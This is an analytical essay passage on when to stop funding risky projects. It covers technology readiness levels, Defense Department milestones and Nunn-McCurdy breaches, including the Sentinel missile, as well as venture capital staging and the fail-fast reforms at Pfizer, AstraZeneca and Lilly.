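Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first version of the scale in the 1970s, with seven levels. NASA later extended it to nine. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, presented the nine-level scale as a way to assess a technology's maturity and to compare different kinds of technology. The definitions below follow the summary in Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*. The battery in the example is invented.

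| Level | What people have shown | A new satellite battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles | Chemists find a material that stores charge unusually well |
| 2 | A possible application | Engineers propose a satellite battery that uses it |
| 3 | Proof of concept | A small sample charges and discharges |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Several cells work together on a bench |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The cells survive vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures in a test chamber |
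| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A complete prototype powers satellite equipment in the chamber |
| 7 | A prototype works in space | The prototype works aboard a test satellite |
| 8 | The finished system passes its flight tests | The final battery passes every test in the satellite it will power |
| 9 | The system works on a real mission | The battery powers the satellite throughout its mission |

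A readiness level describes what has already worked but doesn't show how hard the next step will be. Two batteries could both be at level 4 even if one needs only a stronger case and the other loses its charge in the cold for reasons nobody understands. NASA's guide to readiness assessments also suggests a process for judging the risk of moving to a higher level.

The level also applies to a particular use. If NASA wanted to send the battery to Jupiter, where the radiation is much stronger, its success in Earth orbit would no longer count as a test in the relevant environment. The scale doesn't measure whether the goal is worth reaching, so a battery can reach level 9 even if it costs more than any satellite owner wants to pay.

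### Who decides, and what they need to see

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) explains that the Defense Department's largest programs pass three milestones. For the most expensive or complex programs, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment usually makes the decision. The last column simplifies what that official looks for.

| Milestone | What approval starts | What the program must show |
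|---|---|---|
| A | Work on the riskiest technologies | The armed forces need the capability, and the proposed approach compares well with the alternatives |
| B | Engineering and manufacturing development | The technology works in a relevant environment, and the requirements, cost estimate and budget are consistent |
| C | Production and deployment | Test results support the design, and the factory can build it |

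Readiness levels matter most at Milestone B. US law has traditionally required the approving official to confirm that the technology has worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6, but has allowed a waiver for national security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, prefers level 7 but accepts level 6 for satellites because testing them in space is difficult.

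NASA's space projects go through lettered phases, with a *key decision point* before each. Phase A covers work on the concept and its technology, B the preliminary design, C the final design and construction, and D assembly, testing and launch. Two later phases cover operations and closing the mission down. The decision point before phase C matters most, because NASA then commits to a cost and a schedule. New technology should normally have reached readiness level 6 by the design review before that point. NASA's associate administrator decides for the largest projects, and the head of the responsible directorate decides for most others. They can approve the project, send it back for more work or end it.

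NASA is less formal about earlier research. In aeronautics, a technology generally moves from fundamental research to work on larger systems at readiness level 3 or 4, but NASA has no firm rule.

A DARPA program manager with several competing teams can drop one and keep the others, but an official at Milestone B or C often has only one main contractor. Ending the program may then leave the armed forces with nothing to replace an ageing weapon, so it is especially important not to start such a program too early.

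### Do programs with proven technology do better?

In 2007, GAO reported that costs had risen by 32.3% in weapon programs that began development with immature technology, compared with 2.6% in programs that began with mature technology. Only 16% of the systems it assessed had fully mature technology at the start.

These figures show only an association, since programs that start with immature technology are often more ambitious and might have overrun even if they had waited. Part of the difference may also arise because auditors measure cost growth from an estimate made around the start of development. Suppose that maturing a technology costs $4 billion instead of the expected $1 billion, and that the rest of the work costs $9 billion as planned. If development starts before the technology is mature, its cost rises from an estimated $10 billion to $13 billion, or by 30%. If the department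 matures the technology first, development is estimated at $9 billion and costs $9 billion, so the recorded growth is zero even though the total is still $13 billion.

Maturing the technology first is still the better order, because officials can see the results of the first $4 billion before they commit the other $9 billion.

Many programs still don't work in this order. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route on which a program should finish building a prototype or finish fielding a system within five years. Of the 40 programs that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technologies, some only at level 3 or 4. Of the eight programs GAO examined that were still on the pathway, seven still had immature technology. Eleven programs began without identifying their critical technologies, so nobody could have rated those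 technologies. The Army's XM30 infantry vehicle program didn't identify its critical technologies until seven years after joining.

GAO contrasts these programs with the F-15EX fighter, which started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so it was bound to be easier to develop than a new hypersonic missile, regardless of the department's readiness rules.

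Dubos and colleagues looked for the same relationship in 28 NASA programs. They measured how much longer each program took than its first estimate, as a percentage of that estimate. Programs that started at level 4 took 78% longer on average. The average delay was 57% at level 5, 20% at level 6, 19% at level 7 and 7% at level 8. They fitted these averages with the curve

average delay = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL),

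in which each additional level reduces the expected delay by about 43%.

The curve accounts for 94% of the variation between the five averages, but individual programs varied much more. At every level, at least one program finished almost on time, while the longest delays were roughly two and a half times the average. There were fewer than six programs per level, and each program's level was a cost-weighted average of its components' levels, rounded down. Conrow (2011) later re-examined several of the paper's assertions, including those about probability distributions, in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*.

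These results are more useful for planning than for stopping projects. Dubos and colleagues calculate that a program starting at level 6 should add 43% to its schedule to keep its chance of overrunning to one in five. They assume that delays are normally distributed, but didn't have enough data to check. A manager could reasonably use the figure to set a more cautious launch date, but a low starting level would be a poor kill criterion, since some programs that started at a low level finished on time.

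### What happens when costs grow too much

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 applies to the Defense Department's largest programs. A *critical breach* occurs when a program's unit cost rises 25% above its current baseline or 50% above its original one. The department must then end the program unless it certifies to Congress that:

- the program is essential to national security
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement
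- the new cost estimate is reasonable
- the program matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it
- its managers can control the cost

Unit cost includes a share of development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016), so a program can breach the limit without any technical trouble. Suppose development costs $10 billion and each of 100 aircraft costs another $100 million to build, for a unit cost of $200 million. If the department decides to buy only 50, the unit cost rises to $300 million, which is a critical breach. Decisions to buy fewer units have caused some actual breaches.

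Breaches have become less common, falling from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012. Of the 24 breaches in the later period, 12 were critical. Programs may have improved, but these figures don't establish that, partly because the law doesn't cover middle-tier programs. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* counted 47 programs with a breach in the earlier period, 18 of which had more than one, so certification often didn't keep costs under control.

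The totals don't include how many programs ended. Some did, such as the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, which the department declined to certify in 2008. The department did certify OCX, the ground control system for new GPS satellites, after a critical breach in 2016. Nine years later, in late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition executive recommended cancelling OCX, which had by then taken more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. The 2016 certification looks like a false pass.

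The rule also tends to take effect late. Nearly 40% of the breaches that GAO studied came after the decision to start production, and for breaches between 2012 and 2021 the share was more than half. By the time of that decision, the department has paid for most of the development, so finishing the program may be the better choice even if starting it was a mistake.

### Sentinel

Sentinel is the US Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile in service for more than 50 years. It passed Milestone B in September 2020, when it was expected to cost about $77.7 billion. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach. By then the program was on track to cost about $160 billion, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

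In July 2024 William LaPlante, the under secretary who led the review, certified that Sentinel met all five conditions. The Department of Defense put the cost of a modified program at $140.9 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate. LaPlante withdrew the Milestone B approval and told the Air Force to restructure the program.

Escalation of commitment seems a weak explanation, because LaPlante took the job in 2022 and had not made the original decision. The conditions in the law seem more important. A program that is essential to national security at $78 billion is probably still essential at $141 billion, and the law sets no cost above which the program must end. The case resembles the earlier worked example, in which the payoff was so large that the funder should continue even after a failed test.

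The second condition also takes the military requirement as given. According to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman and critic of Sentinel, complained that the review never addressed whether the country needs its land-based missiles at their current levels. The fourth condition does cover other uses of the money, but the department that wants the missile decides whether that condition is met.

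The Minuteman III is wearing out, and the department may have been right that it had no cheaper way to meet the requirement, so continuing may have been the correct decision. But a presumption that a program will be terminated has little force when the officials who can overturn it believe they have no substitute for the program.

Withdrawing the milestone didn't stop the work either. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) says the service and its contractors kept working on the missile, launch systems and command centres during the restructuring. The Air Force planned to finish the restructuring by the end of 2026 and obtain a new Milestone B decision. That September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the new cost figures weren't ready. If the new baseline is $140.9 billion and the number of missiles stays the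 same, the cost could reach about $176 billion before the next critical breach.

The largest part of the overrun came from launch sites, command centres and the work of converting them from the old system, so better readiness ratings for the missile would not have prevented most of it. Software has since become another serious risk. By February 2026 the Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software design, and the first flight had slipped by about four years to March 2028, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026).

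### Faster decisions since 2025

The Defense Department published a new acquisition strategy in November 2025 that puts more weight on speed. The department plans to replace the formal analysis of alternatives, which has been central to Milestone A, and to manage related programs together. The strategy also suggests that readiness assessments for rapid prototypes could cover only whether the parts work together. That is sensible if each part already works, but risky for the programs that joined the middle tier at technology readiness level 3 or 4.

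Under the strategy, middle-tier programs would also have plans for maturing technology. GAO wants a firmer rule that would require these programs to start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The department has agreed.

One general now manages Sentinel along with other major weapons programs. The general reports to the deputy secretary and can settle disputes that used to pass through several organisations. Someone who manages many programs may find it easier to give one up, as managers at mature drug companies apparently did. But the department created the post to deliver weapons faster, so the general has little reason to look for programs to end.

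Senior leaders did end or cut other programs in 2025. The Army stopped buying the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years of development, and the Navy cut its planned Constellation frigates from 20 to two after more than five. GAO attributes both decisions to long delays caused by development problems. The Army cancelled the Booker under a memorandum on ending obsolete, ineffective or redundant systems. Those criteria concern whether a weapon is still worth having, which readiness levels don't measure.

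## How do venture investors stop funding a company?

A venture investor can end a company by doing nothing, whereas the US Army had to decide to stop buying the Booker. Venture capital funds invest in young, risky companies in *rounds*, buying shares each time. Each round should pay for a result that will change what the company is worth, such as a working prototype or a first group of customers. The company then has to raise another round before its cash runs out. If nobody offers one, it usually has to close or sell itself cheaply.

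Investors therefore don't need the power to shut a company down, and they often lack it. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied contracts for 213 funding rounds in 119 companies, signed between 1986 and 1999 and supplied by 14 venture firms. Investors held most of the board seats in 25% of the rounds, founders held most in 14%, and neither side had a majority in the other 61%. In 79% of the rounds investors could eventually demand their money back, typically after five years, but that right is little use if the company has already spent the money.

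### A small round that decides a large one

*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) gives an example. A company needs $4 million for a first test, which has a 20% chance of success. If the test fails, the company is worthless. If it succeeds, the company needs another $10 million and then has a 40% chance of selling for $100 million.

An investor who committed all $14 million at the start would have an 8% chance of receiving $100 million, and would lose $6 million on average. With the abandonment option, the investor avoids the second payment in 80% of cases, which saves $8 million on average and turns the loss into a gain of $2 million.

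Unlike the funder in the earlier worked example, these investors also have to agree on a price. After a successful test, the company is worth $30 million, or $40 million once it receives the new $10 million, so the second-round investors should get a quarter of the shares. Before the test, the company has a one-in-five chance of being worth $30 million, so it is worth $6 million, and the first investor's $4 million buys two-thirds of it. A good result raises the value fivefold. If the result is doubtful, new investors will offer less or decline to invest, even if the original investor still believes in the company.

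In general, a first round is worth paying for if

p₁ × (p₂V − Y) > X,

where X and Y are the costs of the two rounds, p₁ is the chance that the first test succeeds, p₂ is the chance that the company then succeeds, and V is what it would sell for. In the example, p₁ has to be above 13.3%. If the first test cost $2 million instead of $4 million, 6.7% would be enough.

### Rounds and tranches

A *tranche* is part of a funding round that investors have promised but hold back until the company meets an agreed condition. The contract fixes the share price in advance. In a new round, the company and investors negotiate the price and terms again, and new investors can join.

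Suppose a biotechnology company raises $20 million to develop a drug. Its investors pay $8 million immediately and agree to pay the other $12 million once the company finishes its animal safety studies and gets permission to test the drug in people. A tranche works well here because both sides can describe the milestone in advance and easily check whether the company has reached it. Later the company needs $60 million for a phase II trial. It raises this money in a new round because a fair price for the new shares depends on the phase I results and on how rival drugs have done, which nobody knew when the company signed the first contract.

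Some of the contracts in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample released a tranche of the money when a company completed clinical tests or obtained a patent. But investors held back some of the promised money in only about 15% of all rounds. The figure was 20% for first rounds, which implies about 10% for later ones, perhaps because investors use tranches mainly when they don't yet know the team well.

Many of the conditions were also weak tests of the company's idea. In 8.9% of rounds, investors tied the release of money to actions, such as hiring an executive or getting a new business plan approved. Hiring a good chief executive may be essential, but it doesn't show that the product works. Investors tied the release of money to financial results in 4.2% of rounds and to other kinds of performance, including clinical tests, in only 3.3%.

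Contracts can tie founders' shares to milestones too. In volatile, research-heavy industries, they relied less on explicit targets and more on whether the founder stayed with the company, which is partly up to the board. Kaplan and Stromberg suggest that targets in these industries are noisier measures of performance and easier to game. Research funders who pay in tranches are likely to face the same problem.

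### How long should a round last?

Investors have more chances to stop funding a company when there is less time between funding rounds. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often, and left less time between rounds, in industries with few tangible assets, high research spending, or share prices that depended heavily on future growth.

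A likely reason is that a failed manufacturer leaves machines that investors can sell, while a failed research company may leave very little. Outsiders also find it harder to tell whether research is going well. Kaplan and Stromberg did not find the same industry differences, though their sample was much smaller. After adjusting for other differences, they found that founders who had already built a successful company went about four months longer between rounds.

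*The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing* (Tian, 2011) found that investors farther from a company used more rounds, put less money into each, and left less time between them. Frequent rounds may partly replace the visits and conversations a nearby investor can have.

These studies describe what investors do, so they don't establish the best length for a round. A company that raises more of its money at the start can organise its work more efficiently than one funded in short rounds. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) models the choice as a trade-off between this efficiency and the value of waiting for information. If an experiment takes two years, a review after six months gives the investor little new information and interrupts the team.

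### Investors also find it hard to stop

Venture investors have strong reasons to drop bad companies, since they typically keep at least 20% of the profits on their investments. But *Throwing good money after bad* (Guler, 2007) found that investors became less likely to end an unsuccessful investment as the funding rounds accumulated, even though the expected returns declined. Guler attributes this to political and institutional pressures, which affected even experienced investors in a competitive market.

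Some reluctance to stop funding a company could be rational. Companies that survive several rounds are better on average than those that don't, and they may have less work left. Later investors might also accept lower returns because they take less risk. But these reasons don't explain well why investors keep funding companies they expect to do badly. An investor who stops also has to tell colleagues and the fund's backers that the earlier rounds were a mistake.

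McGrath, who had recommended shutting down uncertain projects that miss their goals, called the result sobering. She suspected that ordinary companies would be far worse at stopping than professional investors. That is plausible because managers usually have less to gain from stopping, but Guler's study doesn't compare the two groups.

### What happened when experiments became cheaper

In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power and storage over the internet. A new web company no longer had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Dropbox, which stores people's files online, started in 2007 and kept those files on Amazon's servers until 2015. It moved them to its own machines once it was large enough for that to be cheaper.

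Ewens and colleagues used this change to study how investors respond to cheaper experiments. Their data cover 2,815 investors and 8,961 companies that received a first round between 2002 and 2010. They compared industries that benefited from Amazon's service, such as software and online retail, with others, such as drugs and semiconductors, before and after 2006. The number of companies receiving a first round rose from about 375 to over 700 a year in the industries that benefited, and from about 350 to 450 in the others.

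The next table shows how much more or less each outcome changed in the industries that benefited. The estimates compare investments by the same investor. "Established" investors had made at least three investments before 2006. An asterisk marks a difference that isn't statistically significant. The percentages are calculated from the published estimates.

| Outcome | All investors | Established investors |
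|---|---|---|
| Size of the first round | −14% | −14% |
| Chance that an investor took a board seat | −3 points* | −5 points |
| Chance of a further round or a sale | −2 points* | −5 points |
| Chance that the company failed | +1 point* | +5 points |
| Rise in value between the first two rounds | +22% | +26% |

This strategy, which investors and journalists call "spray and pray," is to put a little money into many companies, supervise them less, and drop most of them. The table shows a milder pattern. Companies backed by established investors became only modestly more likely to fail, relative to an overall failure rate of 51%. These investors dropped many more companies mainly because they had funded many more. Even the modest increase is notable because earlier research by Tian and Wang had suggested that experienced investors were more tolerant of failure.

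The larger rise in value suggests that investors were funding more long shots, not simply worse companies. In the example above, a company with a 10% chance of passing its first test is worth $3 million before the test and $30 million after passing, a tenfold rise instead of a fivefold one. However, Ewens and colleagues had these valuations for only 1,066 companies, all of which had raised a second round.

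Other changes around 2006 could have contributed, but the results held when Ewens and colleagues left out 2009, the first full year of the financial crisis, and when they left out companies connected to mobile apps. The total amount that surviving companies had raised after three years was also no lower than before, which fits the idea that cloud computing postponed the large spending until investors knew more.

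Cheap experiments should reduce false kills by letting investors test ideas that seem unlikely to succeed. They also draw investors towards ideas they can test quickly. Ewens and colleagues report that complex technologies, where early tests cost more and reveal less, received a smaller share of new investments, but they found no sign that the total amount going to those technologies fell.

### A missing round is not a verdict

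*Financing risk* is the chance that a company can't raise its next round for reasons unrelated to its own progress. The number of venture deals fell by 25% from 2008 to 2009 and then rose by 15% the following year. A company that ran out of money in early 2009 had a much harder time raising more than one with the same results and another year of cash.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, a company that passes its test has only a 60% chance of finding investors for the second round. Out of 100 companies, 20 pass, but 8 of these close anyway. The 80 that fail the test also close, so 8 of the 88 closures, or one in eleven, involve a company with a good result and are not evidence against its idea.

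The risk also stops some companies from starting. The first round is now worth 0.2 × 0.6 × $30 million, or $3.6 million, which is less than the $4 million it costs. An investor who expects others to withdraw should turn the company down, even though its technology has not changed.

Investors can reduce the risk by making the first round larger, so the company can survive a bad year. But they may not be able to recover that money if the test fails, since founders usually want to continue and investors often don't control the board. Investors who fund a larger first round therefore give up some of their option to abandon the company.

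Parry finds that differences in venture activity between the United States and Britain reflect tighter financing and fewer chances to sell companies in Britain, not weaker projects. In a simulation, moving 5% of British venture funding from early to late rounds raised the number of companies that reached the stock market by 15%. No one has tested this as a policy, but the result suggests that a funder should consider who will pay for the next stage before starting many small projects.

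### What a research funder lacks

Venture investors have three advantages when a company fails to raise another round. Outside investors set the price with their own money, which makes the failure more informative. It is also less harmful, because founders can look for another investor and everyone expects many companies to fail.

A research funder usually has no such price. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) describe venture rounds as a series of experiments, and research grants can serve the same purpose. But researchers don't sell shares in a proof or a laboratory method, so nobody has to bid on the result. The funder has to rely on reviewers, who lose little if they are wrong. Asking a second funder to pay for part of the next stage would partly substitute for a price, because that funder would risk its own budget.

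Whether a rejected team can find money elsewhere depends on how many large funders its field has. In 2009 the venture firm Union Square Ventures turned down Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes, because its partners couldn't imagine air mattresses on living-room floors replacing hotel rooms. Other investors funded the company, so Union Square Ventures missed out on a fortune but Airbnb suffered little harm. A team whose field has only one large funder can't turn to another if that funder makes the same mistake.

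Research funders can more easily copy investors' expectation of failure, by spreading their money over many projects and telling teams at the start that most will not get a second grant. But this may put off good researchers who would struggle to find another post. *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) models the same problem for founders. In the model, an investor can attract founders who fear being stopped early if it promises to keep funding them after a bad first result, in exchange for a larger share of the company if it succeeds. A research funder that makes the same promise also gives up the option to stop, but usually gets no share of any success in return.

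## Did drug companies do better when they killed projects earlier?

Drug companies, like venture investors, pay for small experiments before large ones. Around 2010, several decided they were sending too many weak drugs into the large experiments. Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly each changed how they chose and tested drugs, and each later reported a much higher success rate. The improvement looks at least partly real, but choosing better drugs probably explains more of it than killing projects earlier does.

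### Where drugs fail, and what that costs

Work on a new drug usually starts with a *target*, often a protein that seems to contribute to a disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, and the company nominates the best one as a *candidate drug*. After safety tests in animals, the candidate goes through three phases of human trials and then to the regulator.

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives the share of programs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. The calculated figures in the last two columns of the table assume that a program runs one study of average cost in each phase.

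| Stage | Share that pass | Average cost of a study | Programs needed per approval | Spending per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | $30 million | 15.0 | $449 million |
| Phase II | 28.0% | $70 million | 7.1 | $495 million |
| Phase III | 55.0% | $310 million | 2.0 | $614 million |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | | 1.1 | |

Overall, 6.7% of the programs that enter phase I end in approval. On these assumptions, a company needs about $1.56 billion for trials per approval, and only $410 million of that is spent on the drug that succeeds. The true total is higher because the table leaves out laboratory work and the cost of tying up money for years, and because many programs need more than one phase III study.

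*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 14.3% at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, about twice the rate in Chancellor's figures. Much of the gap may come from different counting methods. Chancellor counts each use of a drug as a separate program, while Schuhmacher and colleagues count each drug once and look for its first approval. For example, Pfizer dropped one drug as a treatment for ulcerative colitis but kept developing it for psoriasis. Chancellor's method would record a failure for colitis whatever happened next, but Schuhmacher and colleagues would count the drug as a success if it were approved for psoriasis.

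### The case for failing fast

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Paul, Mytelka and Dunwiddie at Lilly's research laboratories proposed a strategy they called "quick win, fast fail". They argued that a company should spend more on cheap early tests, so that it can drop weak drugs before the expensive trials and put the savings into finding and testing better ones.

*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports estimates that 51% of projects get through discovery research, 69% of the survivors get through preclinical work, 12.8% of those get through clinical trials, and regulators approve 91% of the drugs that companies submit. At those rates, one approval takes 1.1 submissions, 8.6 drugs entering trials, 12.4 entering preclinical work and about 24 discovery projects. If better early evidence doubled the clinical success rate, a company would need half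 as many projects in discovery and preclinical work for each approval.

The timing of failures also affects the cost of each approval. In *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, a paper from the consultancy IQVIA, Roland and Baker imagine two companies that each get 10% of their drugs from phase I to a regulatory filing. At the first, fewer than four in ten drugs pass each of the first two phases, but 90% of those that reach phase III pass it. At the second, about half pass each of the first two phases, but only 40% of those that reach phase III pass it. Each approval costs the first company $2.9 billion and the second $3.5 billion.

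*Torching the Haystack* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which failing fast reduces both development costs and time to market. But these savings are calculated rather than observed, and they depend on how many good drugs the early test stops by mistake.

Suppose a company with the costs and pass rates in the table adds a $10 million test between phases I and II that catches half of the drugs that would have failed phase II. If the test never stops a drug that would have passed, spending per approval falls by 7%, from $1,558 million to $1,450 million. If it also stops 10% of the drugs that would have passed, the saving is only 2%. If it stops about 13% of them, the company saves nothing per approval and has fewer drugs to sell.

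### What an early kill can't do

Stopping drugs sooner reduces the cost of failure but doesn't increase the number of drugs that work. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase I and 10 of them would eventually win approval. A company that stops 50 of the other 90 before phase II saves a lot of money and still gets 10 approvals from the original 100. If it also stops one of the 10 by mistake, it gets nine.

When a company reports that a larger share of its phase I drugs now reaches the market, earlier kills during the trials can't be the direct cause. The company must have started with better or easier drugs, run better trials, or used the money it saved to improve the remaining drugs. Kills before phase I can raise the rate, however, because those projects never enter the count.

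However, ending projects in phase I should raise success rates in phases II and III if it removes mostly weak drugs. Chancellor reports that, across the industry, the share of programs passing phase I fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. He attributes this partly to companies looking for early signs of benefit in patients instead of testing only safety in healthy volunteers. Yet success rates in phases II and III also fell.

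Ending projects earlier may still have helped. Companies have moved into harder diseases, especially cancer, and new drugs face more competition from existing ones, so the later trials might have gone even worse without stricter decisions in phase I. But the industry's figures give no sign that it became better at removing weak drugs early.

### Pfizer asks whether the drug reached its target

Pfizer reviewed 44 programs that reached a decision in phase II between 2005 and 2009. Only 32% of them, or 14, had a positive result. Kelly and West (2020), in *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics*, describe the three "pillars" that Pfizer drew from the review. For a drug that should slow Parkinson's disease by blocking an enzyme in the brain, researchers would need to show that:

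- enough of the drug reaches the brain and stays there long enough
- it binds to the enzyme
- the enzyme becomes less active as a result.

Together these results are *proof of mechanism*, evidence that the drug does what it is meant to do inside the body. If the drug blocks the enzyme and patients still don't improve, the company has learned that blocking this enzyme probably doesn't help. If nobody knows whether the drug reached the brain, a failed trial barely tests the idea.

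According to Kelly and West, the programs with positive results had tested the mechanism in people, while nearly all those that Pfizer terminated had not tested it adequately. Pfizer had therefore paid for phase II trials that couldn't show whether to give up on the target, and some of the ideas it abandoned may have been good.

The review is weaker evidence that the pillars cause success. Pfizer assessed the programs after it knew how they had ended, and understanding a disease well makes it easier both to measure a drug's effect and to find a drug that works. The same problem affects another comparison that Kelly and West cite, in which 24% of cancer drugs developed with biomarkers succeeded, compared with 6% of those developed without them. (A *biomarker* is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as the level of a protein in the blood.) Kelly and West develop biomarkers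 and were arguing for their wider use.

Pfizer's own success rates later rose sharply, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate*.

| | Through 2015 | Through 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 48% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 52% |
| Phase III | 70% | 85% |
| Phase I to approval | 5% | 21% |

The overall rate is the product of the others (0.48 × 0.52 × 0.85 = 0.21), and most of the gain comes from phase II. If only the phase II rate had changed, the overall rate would still have reached 17%. The phase I rate didn't change, so Pfizer was not stopping a larger share of its drugs in phase I, and its phase II trials were going better for some other reason.

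Better evidence on mechanism could be that reason, but so could several other changes at Pfizer. The company had stopped research in neuroscience, where drugs often fail. Roland and Baker add that it concentrated on diseases it knew well, relied less on small-molecule drugs, became stricter about trying old drugs on new diseases, and reformed how it made decisions. No published figures separate the effects of these changes.

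The overall rate also rose from 9% in the figures through 2019 to 21% a year later. A company's judgment doesn't improve that much in a year, but with so few drugs in each phase, a handful of good results, or a bad year dropping out of the average, can change the rate a lot. The gain did last for a while, though. Pfizer's *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed* reports an overall rate of 18% at the end of 2022, and a phase II rate of 60% at the end of 2021, when the industry median was 37%.

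### AstraZeneca and the five Rs

AstraZeneca was slow to end failing projects in the late 2000s. Its drugs did better than average in the early stages and worse than average in phases II and III, so its gates were letting weak drugs through to the expensive trials. Amplion, a vendor of biomarker data, quotes the company's review of its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010, which found that 61 of the 94 projects closed in that period had already entered clinical testing.

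In 2011 AstraZeneca began to judge its projects by five questions, the "5R framework". The right column simplifies them.

| The right... | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| target | Acting on this target should change the course of the disease |
| tissue | Enough of the drug reaches the right part of the body and acts there |
| safety | The useful dose is well below the harmful one |
| patient | Doctors can identify the people most likely to benefit |
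| commercial potential | The drug would be worth paying for alongside existing treatments |

*Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) adds a sixth factor, the right culture, and says it was too early to tell whether the framework had helped. In 2018 the company reported that the share of nominated drug candidates that successfully completed phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

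This rate counts drugs from nomination onward, so killing them earlier in clinical trials can't have raised it directly. AstraZeneca credits much of the improvement to work done before nomination, such as checking targets more carefully and predicting safety problems. A project that fails these checks never becomes a candidate, so it doesn't count as a failure. Stopping projects at this stage can save a lot of money, since laboratory work is cheap compared with trials, but the published rate doesn't include good projects that the stricter checks may have stopped.

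The company also had fewer projects after the reform. To produce four successes, it would need 100 candidates at the old success rate and 21 at the new one. A company that cut its candidates from 100 to fewer than 21 would have a much better success rate but fewer new drugs.

Schuhmacher and colleagues put the time from a drug's first human trial to its approval at eight to ten years. Hardly any drug could therefore have gone from nomination to the end of phase III between 2012 and 2016, so the 19% must mostly combine the results of different drugs at different stages. Nearly all the drugs that finished phase III in those years were nominated before the framework existed. The framework may have helped managers decide which of these drugs deserved a phase III trial and how to design that trial, but it came too late to improve the choice of target.

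BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) credits AstraZeneca with publishing its figures, but objects that they cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug. It argues that a better test is whether the framework can speed up work on new biology. The objection is fair, because evidence that a target is the right one is easiest to get when other companies already have drugs that act on it. Applied strictly, the first question could count against novel targets just because nobody has studied them yet.

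### Lilly and Chorus

Lilly gave the early tests to a separate unit called Chorus. Chorus takes a drug only as far as *proof of concept*, the point at which small, focused trials have shown that the drug is likely to work and has no obvious serious side effects. If the drug passes, another part of the company develops it for the market.

Chorus postpones work that only a successful drug will need. McKinsey's *The road to positive R&D returns* gives the example of two-year studies of whether a drug causes cancer, which companies often start before proof of concept. If 28% of drugs pass proof of concept, a company that starts early pays for three or four of these studies for every drug that needs one. But waiting may delay a drug that works from reaching patients.

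The separation should also make it easier to stop a project. An ordinary development team prepares for a launch from the beginning and loses its project if the answer is no. Chorus staff have done their job once they get a clear answer, even if it is no, and can move on to another drug. Managers at mature drug companies seemed to benefit from a similar arrangement.

Lilly has reported that Chorus saves time and money. But Lilly decides which drugs go to Chorus, so a comparison with its other drugs may partly reflect that choice. A fair test would randomly assign similar drugs to Chorus or the usual teams and follow both groups through phase III.

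Lilly's broader results did improve. Roland and Baker report that its phase III success rate rose from 17% in 2005–2010 to 78% in 2014–2018. Lilly was already running Chorus during the earlier period, so Chorus can't explain the recovery by itself. Between the two periods, the company adopted new rules that favoured fewer, better-studied drugs, required more data before a drug could advance, matched drugs to particular groups of patients earlier, and narrowed the range of diseases it worked on.

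Of the three companies' results, Lilly's fits the fast-fail argument best, because stopping weak drugs before phase III can raise the phase III pass rate. Lilly's pass rates in earlier phases should have fallen if this was the main cause, but held steady or risen if the drugs themselves had improved. The phase III figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How much was a recovery from bad luck?

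Roland and Baker observe that companies have typically begun large efforts to fix research productivity only when their results reached a historic low. Unusually bad results tend to improve even without reform, since some of them were probably due to bad luck.

Suppose that 18 companies each take six drugs into phase III over a few years, and that every drug has a 50% chance of passing. About two of the companies should have no more than one success by luck alone. One success in six is 17%, the same as Lilly's rate in its worst period. If one of these companies then reorganised its research, it should expect three successes from its next six drugs, even if the reorganisation changed nothing.

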